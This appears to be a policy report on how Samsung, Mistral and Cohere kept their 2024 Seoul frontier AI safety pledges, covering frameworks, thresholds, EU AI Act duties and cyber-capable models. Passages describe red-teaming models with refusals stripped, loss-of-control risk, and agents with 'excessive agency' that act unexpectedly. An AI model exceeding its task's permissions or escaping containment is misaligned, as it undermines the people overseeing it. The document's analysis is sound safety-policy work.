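On 22 May 2024, a day after the Seoul commitments were announced, fourteen companies made the Seoul AI Business Pledge. South Korea's science minister, Lee Jong-ho, called it a voluntary commitment to responsible AI development and "benefit-sharing", according to The Korea Times (2024). Eight of the fourteen, including Samsung, Naver and Cohere, had also signed the Seoul commitments. The others included telephone companies and software firms such as Adobe. Cisco joined in August.

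The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul AI Business Pledge* (2024) has three themes: responsible development, innovation and fair access to AI's benefits. The table compares it with the Seoul commitments and with what Samsung published.

| Subject | Seoul commitments | Business Pledge | Samsung's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI covered | Frontier models and systems | The companies' AI in general | AI on devices |
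| Threshold for severe risk | Required | None | None |
| Holding back a model | Required if safeguards cannot reduce the risk enough | None | None |
| Publishing a framework | Required by the Paris summit | Not required | Published, without a date |
| Internal risk management | Required | Required | Described |
| Results from outside evaluators | Considered as appropriate | Considered where appropriate | Not mentioned |
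| Wider social aims | Research on societal risks and help with global challenges | Support for small firms, training and access to computing power | None |

The Business Pledge is much easier to keep. A company could meet most of it with an internal risk policy, a watermarking project and an internship programme.

On its ethics page, updated on 26 June 2026, Samsung says that it joined the easier Business Pledge in May 2024, took part in the Paris summit in February 2025, and fulfilled its commitments under the pledge, "including the announcement of its AI Safety Framework". The page does not mention the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, although Samsung Electronics is on the official list of signatories.

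The claim is partly fair. Signatories of the Business Pledge promised to put risk management policies in place, and the framework is evidence of such a policy. But the requirement to announce a safety framework and the Paris deadline come from the Seoul commitments, not the Business Pledge. Samsung may have confused two documents with similar names from the same week, or it may have preferred to be judged by the less demanding one. No public evidence shows which explanation is correct.

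Even on Samsung's account, the frontier pledge still matters, because the Business Pledge refers to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments by name. Its signatories promise to develop AI responsibly "in line with" those commitments and two other international initiatives. That wording is looser than a direct promise to set thresholds, but a company cannot cite the Business Pledge as a reason to ignore the frontier commitments.

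### Does a maker of small models need a frontier framework?

Samsung does not seem to have defended its choice in public, but it has a good defence, because the pledge covers only frontier AI and Samsung's known models are far below that level. Samsung's *AI Ethics* also promises to match the company's precautions to the level of risk. By that principle, a model that summarises text messages needs tests for bias and privacy more than a test for bioweapons.

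A rough calculation supports the argument. Samsung (2026) puts the training data for its generative AI at about 1 trillion "data points". If each is one token and the model has 30 billion parameters, the training takes:

6 × 30 billion × 1 trillion = 1.8 × 10²³ calculations

That is less than a five-hundredth of the level at which the AI Basic Act's duties for very large models can begin. Samsung does not define a data point, but even twenty times as much data would leave a model of this size far below that level. Samsung has not disclosed the size of Gauss2 Supreme.

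The argument is a convincing reason not to run expensive weapons tests on a 2-billion-parameter phone model, but a less convincing one for having no threshold at all, as it would be for any signatory below the frontier. ITU describes the original signatories, including Samsung, as "frontier-model developers". That label overstates what Samsung's models can do, but Samsung accepted the credit that came with signing. It could have published one page saying that its models were below the frontier, how it had checked, and what result would change that conclusion. G42's shortcut would have been one way to check.

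The on-device scope is also a problem because not all of Samsung's AI runs on devices. Samsung compared its two larger Gauss2 models with the leading open-source models, and its own staff have used Gauss for coding, office work and customer calls. A framework for device AI does not clearly cover these models or uses. Internal use carries less risk than public release, but the Seoul commitments apply to development as well as deployment.

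The pledge covers frontier systems as well as models, and a phone agent built on Gemini or Claude could count as such a system even if Samsung did not train the model. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have their own frameworks and are better placed to test whether their models could help someone make a weapon, but Samsung decides which apps the agent can control and what it may do without asking the user. Paragraph I requires companies to consider this kind of context. On a strict reading, Samsung's frontier duties could therefore come from the models it buys in, which its framework does not discuss. The pledge leaves unclear whether that reading is correct.

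Like Samsung, NVIDIA earns most of its money from hardware, yet it published a framework that METR counts among the twelve. The comparison is imperfect because NVIDIA's models are probably stronger than Samsung's.

### No known revision or government comment

Samsung still linked to the framework from its ethics page in June 2026, five months after the AI Basic Act took effect. It does not appear to have published a revised version. The document has no date or version number, so if Samsung replaced the file, only outsiders who had kept a copy could tell. This makes the fourth step of follow-through unusually hard to check.

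The South Korean government does not appear to have commented publicly on whether a device-safety document satisfies the pledge, although the pledge invites home governments to advise on thresholds. The science ministry could ask Samsung privately whether the company considers any of its models or systems to be frontier AI, and may already have done so. If Samsung answered no, publishing that answer and the reasons for it would reveal no commercial secrets.

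## Mistral: no public framework, but duties under European law

Mistral AI, the Paris company behind the Le Chat assistant, has not published the safety framework it promised in Seoul, but the European Union's AI Act may require it to write one and give it to regulators. That question became more pressing in October 2026, when Mistral released the weights of Large 4, a model it advertises for finding software flaws.

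### What France has given Mistral

The French state has supported Mistral since its first months with investment, contracts and publicity. The sums below are for the whole funding round or project, not the state's share.

| Date | Support | Total sum |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Bpifrance, the state investment bank, joins Mistral's first funding round | €105 million |
| June 2024 | Bpifrance joins a later round | €600 million |
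| February 2025 | The public employment agency, France Travail, announces a partnership | Not public |
| May 2025 | Bpifrance, Mistral, Nvidia and MGX plan a computing campus near Paris | €8.5 billion for the first phase |
| September 2025 | Bpifrance joins a round led by the Dutch company ASML | €1.7 billion |
| January 2026 | The armed forces ministry announces a framework agreement for the use of Mistral's models | Not public |

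Bpifrance's contributions do not appear to be public. ASML alone put €1.3 billion into the 2025 round. The campus, which should eventually draw 1.4 gigawatts, is also an international project, since MGX is an Abu Dhabi investment company that G42 helped to found. France has offered data-centre builders prepared sites and faster connections to its largely nuclear grid, but this offer is not specific to Mistral.

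On 9 February 2025, President Macron urged television viewers to download Mistral's chatbot, Le Chat, instead of ChatGPT. The Paris summit, Mistral's deadline for publishing a safety framework, opened the next day.

France also defended Mistral's interests while the EU was negotiating the AI Act. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for general-purpose models and proposed codes of conduct instead, with no penalties at first. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who had become a Mistral adviser and shareholder, argued publicly for lighter rules. The final law kept binding safety duties, but only for the most powerful models. Open-weight models are exempt from some of the Act's paperwork, but not from these safety duties.

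There is no public sign that France made its support conditional on a safety framework, though the armed forces ministry would have been well placed to ask for one.

### Last of nine

The Future of Life Institute gave Mistral 0.33 out of 4.3, the lowest score of the nine companies in its Summer 2026 index. The evidence dates from 3 June 2026 or earlier, when Mistral's flagship model was Large 3.

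| Domain | Grade | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | F | No published tests of Large 3 for biological, chemical or cyber risks |
| Current harms | F | Poor results on safety benchmarks |
| Safety frameworks | F | No public framework |
| Existential safety | F | Little sign of a strategy for controlling far more capable AI |
| Governance and accountability | F | No published whistleblowing policy, and little else to assess |
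| Information sharing | D− | Signed two pledges, but published neither the model's standing instructions nor a description of its intended behaviour |

The institute had so little material on Mistral to show its panel for the safety framework domain that it filled part of the company's column with the text of the Seoul commitments, marked "just for reference". One reviewer considered such commitments too generic to earn much credit.

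Other companies received several of the same grades. Six of the nine got an F for existential safety, and four got an F for risk assessment. DeepSeek's grades match Mistral's in every domain except current harms, where DeepSeek got a D−. The gap between them at the bottom of the table is therefore small and comes mostly from benchmark results.

The institute found no commitment by Mistral to report serious incidents to governments. Mistral, whose home country belongs to the G7, also did not submit a report to the group's voluntary scheme for AI developers. The three Chinese companies did not either, but the institute noted that they are based outside the G7. On governance, some reviewers pointed out that Mistral had no reported cases of retaliation against whistleblowers, though this may mean only that nobody has looked for them.

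### What Mistral has published since

Mistral opened a public preview of Large 4 on 6 October 2026 and released the weights on 29 October, after three more weeks of training. The model has 1 trillion parameters and uses about 50 billion of them at a time. The compressed version runs on four Nvidia B200 or B300 chips, according to *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026). Euronews' *Mistral releases latest AI model for download* (2026) notes that a company can run the model on its own servers. A criminal group with the money to rent the hardware could also run it.

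The main safety result published with the weights is a refusal rate. Mistral tested Large 4 on the cyber-related prompts in three public collections, and the model refused 96.6% of the malicious requests. Its preview version had refused 95%, Kimi K3 94% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 51%. This is a good result for an open model, and the kind of evidence missing from the institute's file on Large 3. But the model still failed to refuse about one malicious request in thirty, and anyone with the weights can retrain it to refuse less.

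Mistral has also released a safety classifier with open weights, a small model that checks text and images for harmful content. Developers can use it to filter what another model receives and produces. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* reports that the classifier outperforms models up to seven times its size. It is a useful safeguard, but it does not define which abilities Mistral would consider too dangerous to release.

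Mistral openly declines to discuss its training data. Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* scored the company zero on disclosing how it acquires data, and quoted its help page: "We do not communicate on our training datasets."

Mistral does not appear to have published a framework since the institute's June cut-off. It also does not seem to have announced whether Large 4 counts as a model with "systemic risk", the AI Act category with the heaviest duties.

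### When the AI Act requires a framework

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet among the models in this category. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. A provider that considers its model an exception must make that case to the Commission.

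The Act's definition of systemic risk, much like the Seoul pledge's definition of frontier AI, refers to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. An important difference is that a company can quietly decide its model falls short of the pledge's definition, whereas the Act's computing threshold forces the company to address whether its model qualifies. The threshold is rough, however. In artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, drafters of the rules for these models say they expected the rules to apply to only 5 to 15 providers, and question whether a threshold that suited the models of 2024 will keep working.

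Mistral has not disclosed how much computation Large 4 took, but it did reveal that it used 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips. Each can perform about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ calculations per second at a precision commonly used for training. If they ran at 35% of that speed on average, which is an assumption, the total would be:

3,800 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 ≈ 3.3 × 10¹⁸ calculations per second

At that rate, the chips would reach 10²⁵ calculations in about 35 days, and training a flagship model can easily take longer. A second estimate uses the rule of thumb that training takes six calculations per parameter per token. With 49 billion parameters in use, Large 4 would cross the threshold at about 34 trillion tokens, which is a lot but not unusual for a recent large model. Large 4 is therefore probably near or above the threshold. Epoch AI has estimated that training an older model, Mistral Large 2, took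 about twice the threshold amount.

The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. The Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, when it gained the power to demand information, examine models and order recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mistral released Large 4 two months after these powers began. Models released before August 2025, such as Large 2, have until August 2027 to comply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying other parts of the Act, mainly those on high-risk uses such as hiring, but not these enforcement powers.

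Companies can show they comply by following the Code of Practice, which Mistral has signed. The Code's safety chapter applies only to providers of systemic-risk models. These providers must write a safety framework, apply it, keep it up to date and give it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

| Subject | Seoul commitments | Safety chapter of the Code |
|---|---|---|
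| Risks | Severe risks, without a definition | At least four: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation |
| Thresholds | Set by the company | Set by the company for each systemic risk, with safety margins |
| Serious incidents | No specific duty | Report to the authorities within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| Who receives the framework | The public | The AI Office |
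| Penalty | None | Fines under the AI Act |

The list of risks comes from *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI. On paper, the Code is much stronger than the Seoul commitments. If Large 4 is above the threshold, Mistral may have stricter duties than those commitments gave it.

### A framework in Brussels is not a published one

Suppose Mistral concluded in August 2026 that Large 4 would pass the threshold. It would notify the Commission and, under the Code, finish its framework at least two weeks before launch, by 22 September. It would then give the AI Office access to the full text. At launch it would also give the office a model report describing the model, its risks and the safeguards. Neither document would appear on Mistral's website.

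The Code would allow Mistral to keep its framework private. It asks companies to publish a summary of their framework only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. Mistral could decide that no summary was necessary, and the public would not learn whether the AI Office agreed. Something like this may already have happened.

An unpublished framework would not keep the Seoul promise, because paragraph VII lets a company withhold sensitive details but not the framework itself. Any framework written for Mistral Large 4 would also be more than a year and a half late.

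A confidential framework would still be useful, because the Commission could check it against the AI Act and impose fines or order a recall, whereas nobody can enforce the Seoul commitments. If Mistral has one, it has done much of the work the pledge describes and failed only to make it public. That would be a smaller failing than having no thresholds at all, but outsiders cannot tell which is the case.

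Secrecy is hard to justify on security grounds, because other companies have published their frameworks. Anthropic has published a separate compliance framework for the AI Act and a Californian law. METR (2025) has drafted an outline of a framework based on the Code, with sections on public documentation and a log of changes. Mistral could fill in such an outline and remove any details that would help an attacker. Meta refused to sign the Code but has published a framework, so signing the Code is a poor guide to whether a company will publish a framework.

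### The pledge applied to a cyber model for banks

In April 2026 Anthropic revealed Mythos, a model that found thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers and wrote working attacks for them. Anthropic gave access only to selected partners, which left out most European banks. By May, Mistral was discussing a cybersecurity model with European banks, according to *Mistral developing new AI model for banks lacking Mythos access*, a Bloomberg report in The Star. Mistral declined to comment. It is unclear whether this became a separate product, but Large 4 can do the same kind of work.

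A bank would use such a model to find a flaw in its payment software, prove that the flaw is real and repair it. A thief needs the first two steps as well. Under the Seoul commitments, Mistral would have to do the following before release:

1. **Set a threshold.** For example, the risk becomes intolerable if the model lets someone without specialist training break into a well-defended bank.
2. **Test the model without its refusals.** Testers would retrain it to stop refusing, give it hacking tools and let it attack a realistic copy of a bank's network. Mistral would consider results from outside testers and the French government, as appropriate.
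3. **Choose safeguards to fit the form of release.** If Mistral runs the model on its own servers, it can check who the customers are, record what they do and cut off anyone who attacks a system they do not own. None of these safeguards would survive the release of the weights.
4. **Decide.** If the model crosses the threshold, Mistral might still be able to offer it to approved banks through its own service. It could not publish the weights unless it had another way to bring the risk back below the threshold.
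5. **Report.** Mistral would publish the threshold and an outline of the results, and explain what part outsiders played.

Mistral did some of this with Large 4. Between the preview and the release of the weights, it arranged for security companies, vetted partners and "state authorities" to attack a version with reduced moderation and stronger cyber abilities. This goes further than testing refusals alone, and it fits the part of the pledge about considering evaluations by governments, although Mistral did not name the authorities.

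The other steps have gaps. Mistral has not published a threshold, so nobody outside the company can tell what result would have stopped the release. The model also changed during testing. Its score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of computer work through typed commands, rose from 28% to 41% between the preview and the final version. Mistral would need to show that the testers, or at least its own staff, had repeated the tests for dangerous capabilities on the final version.

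The results Mistral did publish cover only some of the skills an attacker needs. Large 4 scored 51% on an index of finding, reproducing and repairing software flaws, and the preview solved 93% of the exercises in Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. Claude Opus 4.7 had already scored 96% on most of the same exercises, and Anthropic considers such tests close to useless for telling the best models apart. Neither result shows whether Large 4 could carry out a complete attack on a company's network. British government researchers tested Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 in simulations of such attacks. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 "High" for cyber risk, a level at which its framework requires extra safeguards.

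Mistral has a serious argument for releasing the weights anyway. Defenders often have to reproduce a flaw before they can fix it, and several closed models refuse to help. A bank that depends on a foreign provider could also lose access during an attack. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, whose weights are also public, scored 57% on the same index, six points more than Large 4. If criminals can already download a stronger model, releasing Large 4 adds little to what they can do.

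That last point may well be right, but the index leaves out much of what an attack involves. DeepSeek's model could be better at finding and reproducing flaws and still be worse at breaking into a network. Mistral also weakens the argument that Large 4 adds nothing by advertising it as one of the strongest cybersecurity models in the world. In cybersecurity at least, Mistral would struggle to claim that the pledge's definition of frontier AI does not apply to it.

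### How Mistral's leaders talk about risk

Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, has doubted warnings about extreme risks for years, and the Future of Life Institute has collected several of his statements. In 2024 he said that talk of artificial general intelligence was "about creating God" and that he did not believe in it. He also argued that there was little scientific evidence for existential risk, or for the claim that language models could help make biological weapons. In February 2026 he called such warnings "distraction tactics" and said that the biggest near-term risk was AI's influence on how people think and vote. He suspects that some large companies exaggerate the dangers to obtain rules that would shut out smaller rivals.

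At a hearing of the French National Assembly in May 2026, Mensch described the discussion of Mythos as "fear-mongering", saying that existing models could already detect flaws. But he also said that letting Mythos scan the French military's source code would create an "irreparable dependency". His main concern about a powerful foreign model is that France would not control it. Mistral's answer is to offer open weights, which make the risks covered by the Seoul commitments harder to manage.

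Constantin (2026), in *'A cover for the negligence'*, reports that in September he accused some competitors of using the American safety debate to hide their own carelessness. But he also said that AI agents with many tools "can go and do things that you do not expect" and that companies need systems to contain them. This is a real concern about loss of control, though on the scale of a single company's systems. Mistral supplies its business customers with software to monitor their agents. One day earlier, OpenAI had cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not meet its safety standards, which is the kind of decision paragraph IV asks for.

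In the same interview, Mensch said that the American companies' lead was "not extremely large" and that Mistral's next generation of models would narrow it considerably. Mistral had no plans to slow down. If he is right about the gap, any excuse based on having weaker models will soon no longer hold.

The institute's panel found Mistral more dismissive of frontier risk than any of the other eight companies. It recommended that Mistral publish a full framework, explain how it would keep control of advanced models, and improve its results on safety benchmarks. Mistral does not appear to have replied publicly.

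Mensch signed a pledge about severe risks, and a published framework would be a good place to defend his view that some warnings are exaggerated. He may be right, and large companies do have an interest in rules that their rivals cannot afford to follow. Mistral could state what evidence would convince it that a model helps with biological weapons, test its models for that, and publish the results.

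## Cohere: a framework published on time that sets aside most severe risks

Cohere, a Toronto company that sells language models to businesses and governments, announced its safety framework on 11 February 2025, the second and last day of the Paris summit. The framework was on time if the deadline covered the whole summit, and a day late if the deadline was the opening. It covers problems that business customers already have, such as insecure code and biased hiring. It sets no thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks or loss of human control, and Cohere explains at some length why it left most of these risks out.

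### What Canada has given Cohere

Federal bodies had put money into Cohere well before the government committed to a direct stake in October 2026.

| Date | Support | Sum | Known safety condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Two federal bodies, Export Development Canada and the pension manager PSP Investments, join a funding round | US$500 million for the whole round | None |
| December 2024 | The federal government promises money for computing power | Up to C$240 million | None |
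| August 2025 | Cohere and the government agree to explore uses of AI in public services | No sum | None |
| September 2025 | The Business Development Bank of Canada, also federal, invests alongside Nexxus Capital Management | US$100 million between them | None |
| October 2026 | The government commits to a direct equity stake | Up to C$1.6 billion | Keep working with the Canadian AI Safety Institute |

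Bloomberg's *Nvidia-Backed Cohere Valued at $7 Billion as Capital Flows In* (2025) gives the September 2025 figures, and Hemmadi's *Cohere raises another US$100M as BDC joins backers* (2025) lists the federal bodies that already held shares. The computing funding matters most for the framework because Canada promised it two months before Cohere published the framework. The government could have asked for capability thresholds in return, but there is no public sign that it did.

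*'Frontier fatalism'* (Dina, 2026) reports that the October 2026 stake is part of a funding round that aims to raise C$7 billion at a valuation of C$35.7 billion. Cohere has not disclosed how much of this it has raised so far, according to Sacra, an investment research firm. If Canada pays the full C$1.6 billion at that valuation, it will own roughly 4% of the company. A stake that size carries few votes, but the government will pay in stages and receive regular progress reports, so it has more influence than its votes alone would give it.

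Most of the conditions are economic. By 2030, Cohere must create at least 1,000 technical jobs in Canada and commit at least C$1.7 billion to computing infrastructure there, according to the Prime Minister's announcement. It must also stay incorporated and headquartered in Canada. The safety condition has no numerical target or deadline. Unless the unpublished agreement requires more, Cohere could meet it without revising its framework or letting the institute test a model before release.

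Prime Minister Mark Carney said at the announcement that "it is in all our interests for Cohere to succeed". The government expects the money to let Cohere build "far more advanced models", which will make severe risks more relevant to the company than they were in early 2025.

### A German partner

Cohere announced its plan to merge with Aleph Alpha in April 2026. Schwarz Group, the retailer that owns Lidl, committed $600 million in financing to the deal, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI startups Cohere, Aleph Alpha to merge with $600M in new funding* (2026). The two companies signed the final agreement on 16 September, when the merger still needed regulatory approval. CFi.CN's *Cohere合并Aleph Alpha角逐企业安全可信AI市场* (2026) reports that Aleph Alpha's co-chief executive, Ilhan Scheer, is to become Cohere's chief operating officer and that Schwarz's cloud business will supply computing power.

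Aleph Alpha had already given up building frontier models in favour of software that integrates AI, so Cohere gains mainly European customers and infrastructure. In the merger release, Cohere (2026) promised "unique governance safeguards tied to digital sovereignty". Sovereignty here concerns who controls the technology, not how dangerous a model could become. The European business may still affect severe risks indirectly. Cohere has signed the EU's Code of Practice, which would require it to give regulators the thresholds its public framework lacks if one of its models were powerful enough.

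### Four harms, rated for the office

In the framework, Cohere (2025) sorts the risks from its models into two categories. One is malicious use, such as generating content for cybercrime or child sexual exploitation. The other is harmful output in ordinary use, such as an inaccurate answer that damages someone's interests. Cohere rates four example harms by likelihood and severity.

| Harm | Example | Likelihood | Severity |
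|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminatory results | Summarising CVs for hiring managers | High | High |
| Insecure code | Writing code for a company's developers | Medium to high | Medium to high |
| Child sexual abuse material | Stories from an AI writing assistant | Low | Very high |
| Malware | Code that helps a criminal spread malicious software | Low | High to very high |

Both "low" ratings depend on the assumption that employers control what their staff may do with company tools. Cohere acknowledges that the same models would have a different risk profile in a consumer chatbot.

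The ratings are sensible for a bank's internal assistant. They also show that Cohere focuses on business customers, since the harms it considers likely are the ones that could get a customer sued or hacked. Of the four, only malware comes close to the severe risks that the Seoul commitments address, and Cohere does not say how good a model would have to be at writing it before the risk became unacceptable.

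### Security controls

Security is the most developed part of the framework. Cohere uses several layers of protection, so that an intruder who gets past one still faces the others:

- multifactor authentication, with access that depends on a person's role and lasts only as long as they need it;
- tighter limits on access to the weights of unreleased models;
- continuous monitoring of its cloud systems and staff devices;
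- an outside penetration test (a simulated break-in) before each significant model release;
- payments to people who find and report flaws.

The framework aligns the programme with SOC 2 Type II, a common audit standard for companies that handle other people's data. It also lists "excessive agency" among the risks after release. This software security term describes an AI system with more freedom to act than its task requires, and is the closest the document comes to discussing loss of control.

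Cohere's measures against misuse depend on where the customer runs the model. On its own service, Cohere watches for attempts to produce harmful output and cuts off abusive accounts. Many customers run the models on their own servers, where Cohere has no access to their data or systems and relies on them to notice misuse. Sacra estimates that these private deployments account for about 85% of Cohere's revenue.

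### A launch test that looks backwards

Cohere's chief executive has delegated the final say on whether a model is ready to the chief scientist. Under what the company calls a "bright line" test, a model can launch if evaluations show "no significant regressions" from previously launched versions. Staff must investigate and fix any regression before launch.

Comparing a new model with its predecessor is a normal way to keep software quality from slipping, but it cannot detect a model that has become dangerously capable. In a hypothetical example, Cohere's current model refuses 97% of requests for malware, and the code it writes when a refusal fails is crude. Its successor also refuses 97%, but the malicious code it writes could shut down a hospital network. The new model passes because its refusal rate has not fallen and its coding has improved. Under a capability threshold, the improvement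 in coding would be the reason to stop and look more closely.

Comparing each model with earlier versions can also miss a gradual decline. If the refusal rate fell by half a percentage point with each release, each drop might be too small to count as significant, but after ten releases the share of malicious requests the model fails to refuse would have risen from 3% to 8%. A fixed minimum refusal rate would prevent this.

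### Last of twelve

METR found four of its nine common elements in Cohere's framework: security for model weights, deployment mitigations, accountability and a process for updates. The framework has no capability thresholds and no conditions for halting deployment or development. METR also found no commitment to bring out a model's full abilities in tests and no concrete timetable for testing. The launch test can delay a release only if the model has become worse at something.

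Stelling and colleagues gave the framework 8%, the lowest score of the twelve. Naver's first framework came just above it.

| Dimension | Cohere | Naver (2024) | Median of the twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 7% | 7% | 16% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 5% | 7% | 17% |
| Risk treatment | 12% | 8% | 21% |
| Risk governance | 7% | 18% | 20% |
| **Overall** | **8%** | **10%** | **18%** |

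Cohere scored higher than Naver on risk treatment, which includes security. It came last because of its governance score, and would have finished slightly ahead of Naver if the two had scored the same on governance. On one governance criterion, having a dedicated executive risk officer, Cohere's 25% was among the better results, since the median was zero.

These criteria measure how companies manage catastrophic risks, which Cohere deliberately left out of its framework, and that explains much of its score. But the pledge Cohere signed is about severe risks, and in its announcement Cohere (2025) presented the framework as part of its Seoul commitments.

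### Why Cohere left out weapons and autonomy

Cohere gives a fair description of other companies' approach, which is to set thresholds for abilities related to radiological and nuclear weapons, autonomy, self-replication or biological risk, and to treat a model that reaches one as unacceptable without further measures. Cohere objects that research on these dangers is too immature to support such thresholds. In its view, many studies don't clearly explain how a model's ability would lead to real harm, or don't have a sound method for measuring it.

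Cohere's main example is biology. Making a biological weapon takes materials, equipment and laboratory skill as well as information. Cohere argues that existing research looked mostly at information and had not systematically compared language models with other sources, such as the internet. A model adds little if a novice can find the same instructions with a search engine.

Cohere limits its assurance work to risks that are "known, measurable, or observable today". It also says that risk depends on where a model runs, who can use it and what data it can access, so an ability that would be alarming in a public chatbot may be harmless in an insurer's document search tool.

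Both points have merit. Early studies of biological risk often tested knowledge more than practical skill, and thresholds that a company cannot measure are of little use. The setting also matters, because a bank knows who its employees are and can dismiss them for misuse, while a public chatbot may have millions of anonymous users.

### What the pledge asks for

Neither point is a reason to have no thresholds. Under paragraph II, Cohere had to say at what level a severe risk would become intolerable, which it could do without believing the risk was likely. Such a statement is more useful when evidence is weak, because it commits the company in advance to what would count as strong evidence. If later research showed that a threshold was badly chosen, Cohere could revise it.

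The pledge also allows thresholds based on the setting in which a model is used, so Cohere could have written one that followed its own reasoning. For example, it could have promised not to offer a model outside approved customers' systems if the model, with its refusals removed, could break into a well-defended company network. This rule would not affect the insurer's document search.

Cohere's argument that risks are low because businesses use its models does not hold for open weights. Cohere published the weights of one of its strongest models, Command R+, for non-commercial use in April 2024, ten months before the framework. It now advertises Command A+, its most powerful language model yet, as "available open-source". People who download a model can use it outside any company, with no acceptable-use policy or security team to stop them from creating the malware that Cohere rates as unlikely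 "in enterprise contexts". The framework has no separate assessment for open-weight releases.

In June 2025, Cohere also offered its models to allied governments through a partnership with the software company Second Front. Cohere (2025) pointed to the framework in making this offer and called defence and intelligence services early adopters. Military users may want some of the capabilities that would worry a bank.

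### How the evidence has changed

Cohere's complaint about biology was stronger when the company made it than it is now. Later in February 2025, OpenAI reported that a version of its deep research tool without safeguards was close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. METR notes that Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet in uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps novices. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological weapons.

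Some of the later evidence supports Cohere's view that a model's answers are only one part of the problem. In mid-2025 the research group Active Site ran a randomised trial in a real laboratory, much the kind of study Cohere had asked for. Novices with access to language models did not complete the full set of tasks significantly more often than novices with only the internet. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the result is a poor guide to how much the models of late 2026 would help novices.

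The evidence on cyberattacks is much clearer, particularly the working attacks that Anthropic's Mythos produced. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all cited dangerous cyber and bioweapon capabilities. Their statements are weaker evidence than the attacks, because all three also want a say in how governments regulate the most powerful models.

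Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, distrusts them for that reason. Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, his September 2026 essay, compares the large American laboratories to a cartel. He notes that American regulators gave three credit-rating firms a privileged position in 1975, and that these firms later gave top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the financial crisis. Two days after publishing the essay, he told an investment summit in Toronto that AI's risks were real but that a few Silicon Valley companies should not dictate the response, according to L'Écho de Laval's *Les entreprises ne devraient pas s'autoréguler sur la sécurité en IA*.

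This is a reasonable worry about regulation, but the Seoul commitments let each company choose its own thresholds, so Cohere could set one without accepting anybody else's. Gomez's criticism of the rating firms could also apply to Cohere. He objects partly because they were paid by the issuers they rated, and the executive who makes Cohere's launch decision works for the company selling the model.

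In the same essay, Gomez writes that "cyber offense is getting cheaper faster than defenses are getting better". Dangerous cyber ability is therefore now a known and observable risk by Cohere's own standard. The company could add a threshold for it without settling the argument about biology or self-replicating AI.

Cohere's models may have been too weak to pose severe risks in 2025, and the same could be true of Command A+. But Cohere did not make this argument in its framework, where it described its models as "cutting-edge".

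### Still version 1.0

Cohere called the document V1.0 and promised to update it as practices developed. In early December 2026, almost 22 months later, its website still carried the same document and presented it as the first published version. Cohere has therefore neither weakened its framework nor updated it in response to the newer evidence.

There is little evidence of whether Cohere applies the framework. The company promises to publish results from bias tests, and says its red-teaming has led to a test of whether models still follow safety instructions when someone rewords them. It does not seem to have published a comparison of any named model's hacking or biology skills with a limit. The framework requires only that each model be no worse than the last, so even a full set of launch results would show only that.

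## What the governments behind the pledge did after the deadline

Cohere's framework has not changed since February 2025, and no government is known to have asked for a better one. No government seems to have pressed the other five developers either, although South Korea helped arrange the pledge and France hosted the summit where the frameworks were due.

### What governments promised in Seoul

South Korea's science minister, Lee Jong-ho, said on the day of the signing that he expected companies to take effective safety measures at every stage, from design to use. He also hoped they would work with the new national AI safety institutes, according to the UK government.

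A day later, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union issued the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). In it, they recognised a role in setting up frameworks to manage the risks of frontier models in their countries, and an "increasing role" in promoting credible outside evaluations of frontier models built there that could pose severe risks. The four home governments of the six developers therefore all accepted some responsibility for outside testing.

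The ministers also planned to work with companies and researchers on shared thresholds for severe risk, and aimed to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* quotes Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, as saying that companies would set "thresholds of risk beyond which they won't release their models" and that countries would decide together where risks become severe.

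With shared thresholds, such as an agreed definition of serious help with a biological weapon, Cohere could not have left the subject out so easily, and outsiders could have compared G42's threshold with a common standard. But the ministers' wording was weak. A government could avoid the duty to promote testing by deciding that no model built in its country was dangerous enough, just as a company could avoid the pledge by deciding the same about its own models.

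### The Paris deadline

Many companies published frameworks just before the summit. Meta released its framework on 3 February 2025, and Google DeepMind revised its own the next day. G42 followed on 6 February, Microsoft on 8 February, Amazon on 10 February and Cohere on 11 February. OpenAI, which already had a framework, said at the time of the summit that it was reviewing its own rules, and cited the Seoul commitments. While these documents were coming out, MLex described responses to earlier international pledges as "patchy".

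The deadline seems to have influenced companies, although nobody enforced it. Six releases or revisions in nine days are unlikely to be a coincidence, and a company that had published nothing risked awkward questions in Paris. However, the deadline did not influence every company, and the pledge has no later one that could have the same effect.

The official summit statement put little pressure on the missing companies (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). It praises the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on safety and adds, "we note the voluntary commitments launched there". It does not mention the deadline or the frameworks, and it contains none of the shared thresholds that ministers had hoped to propose.

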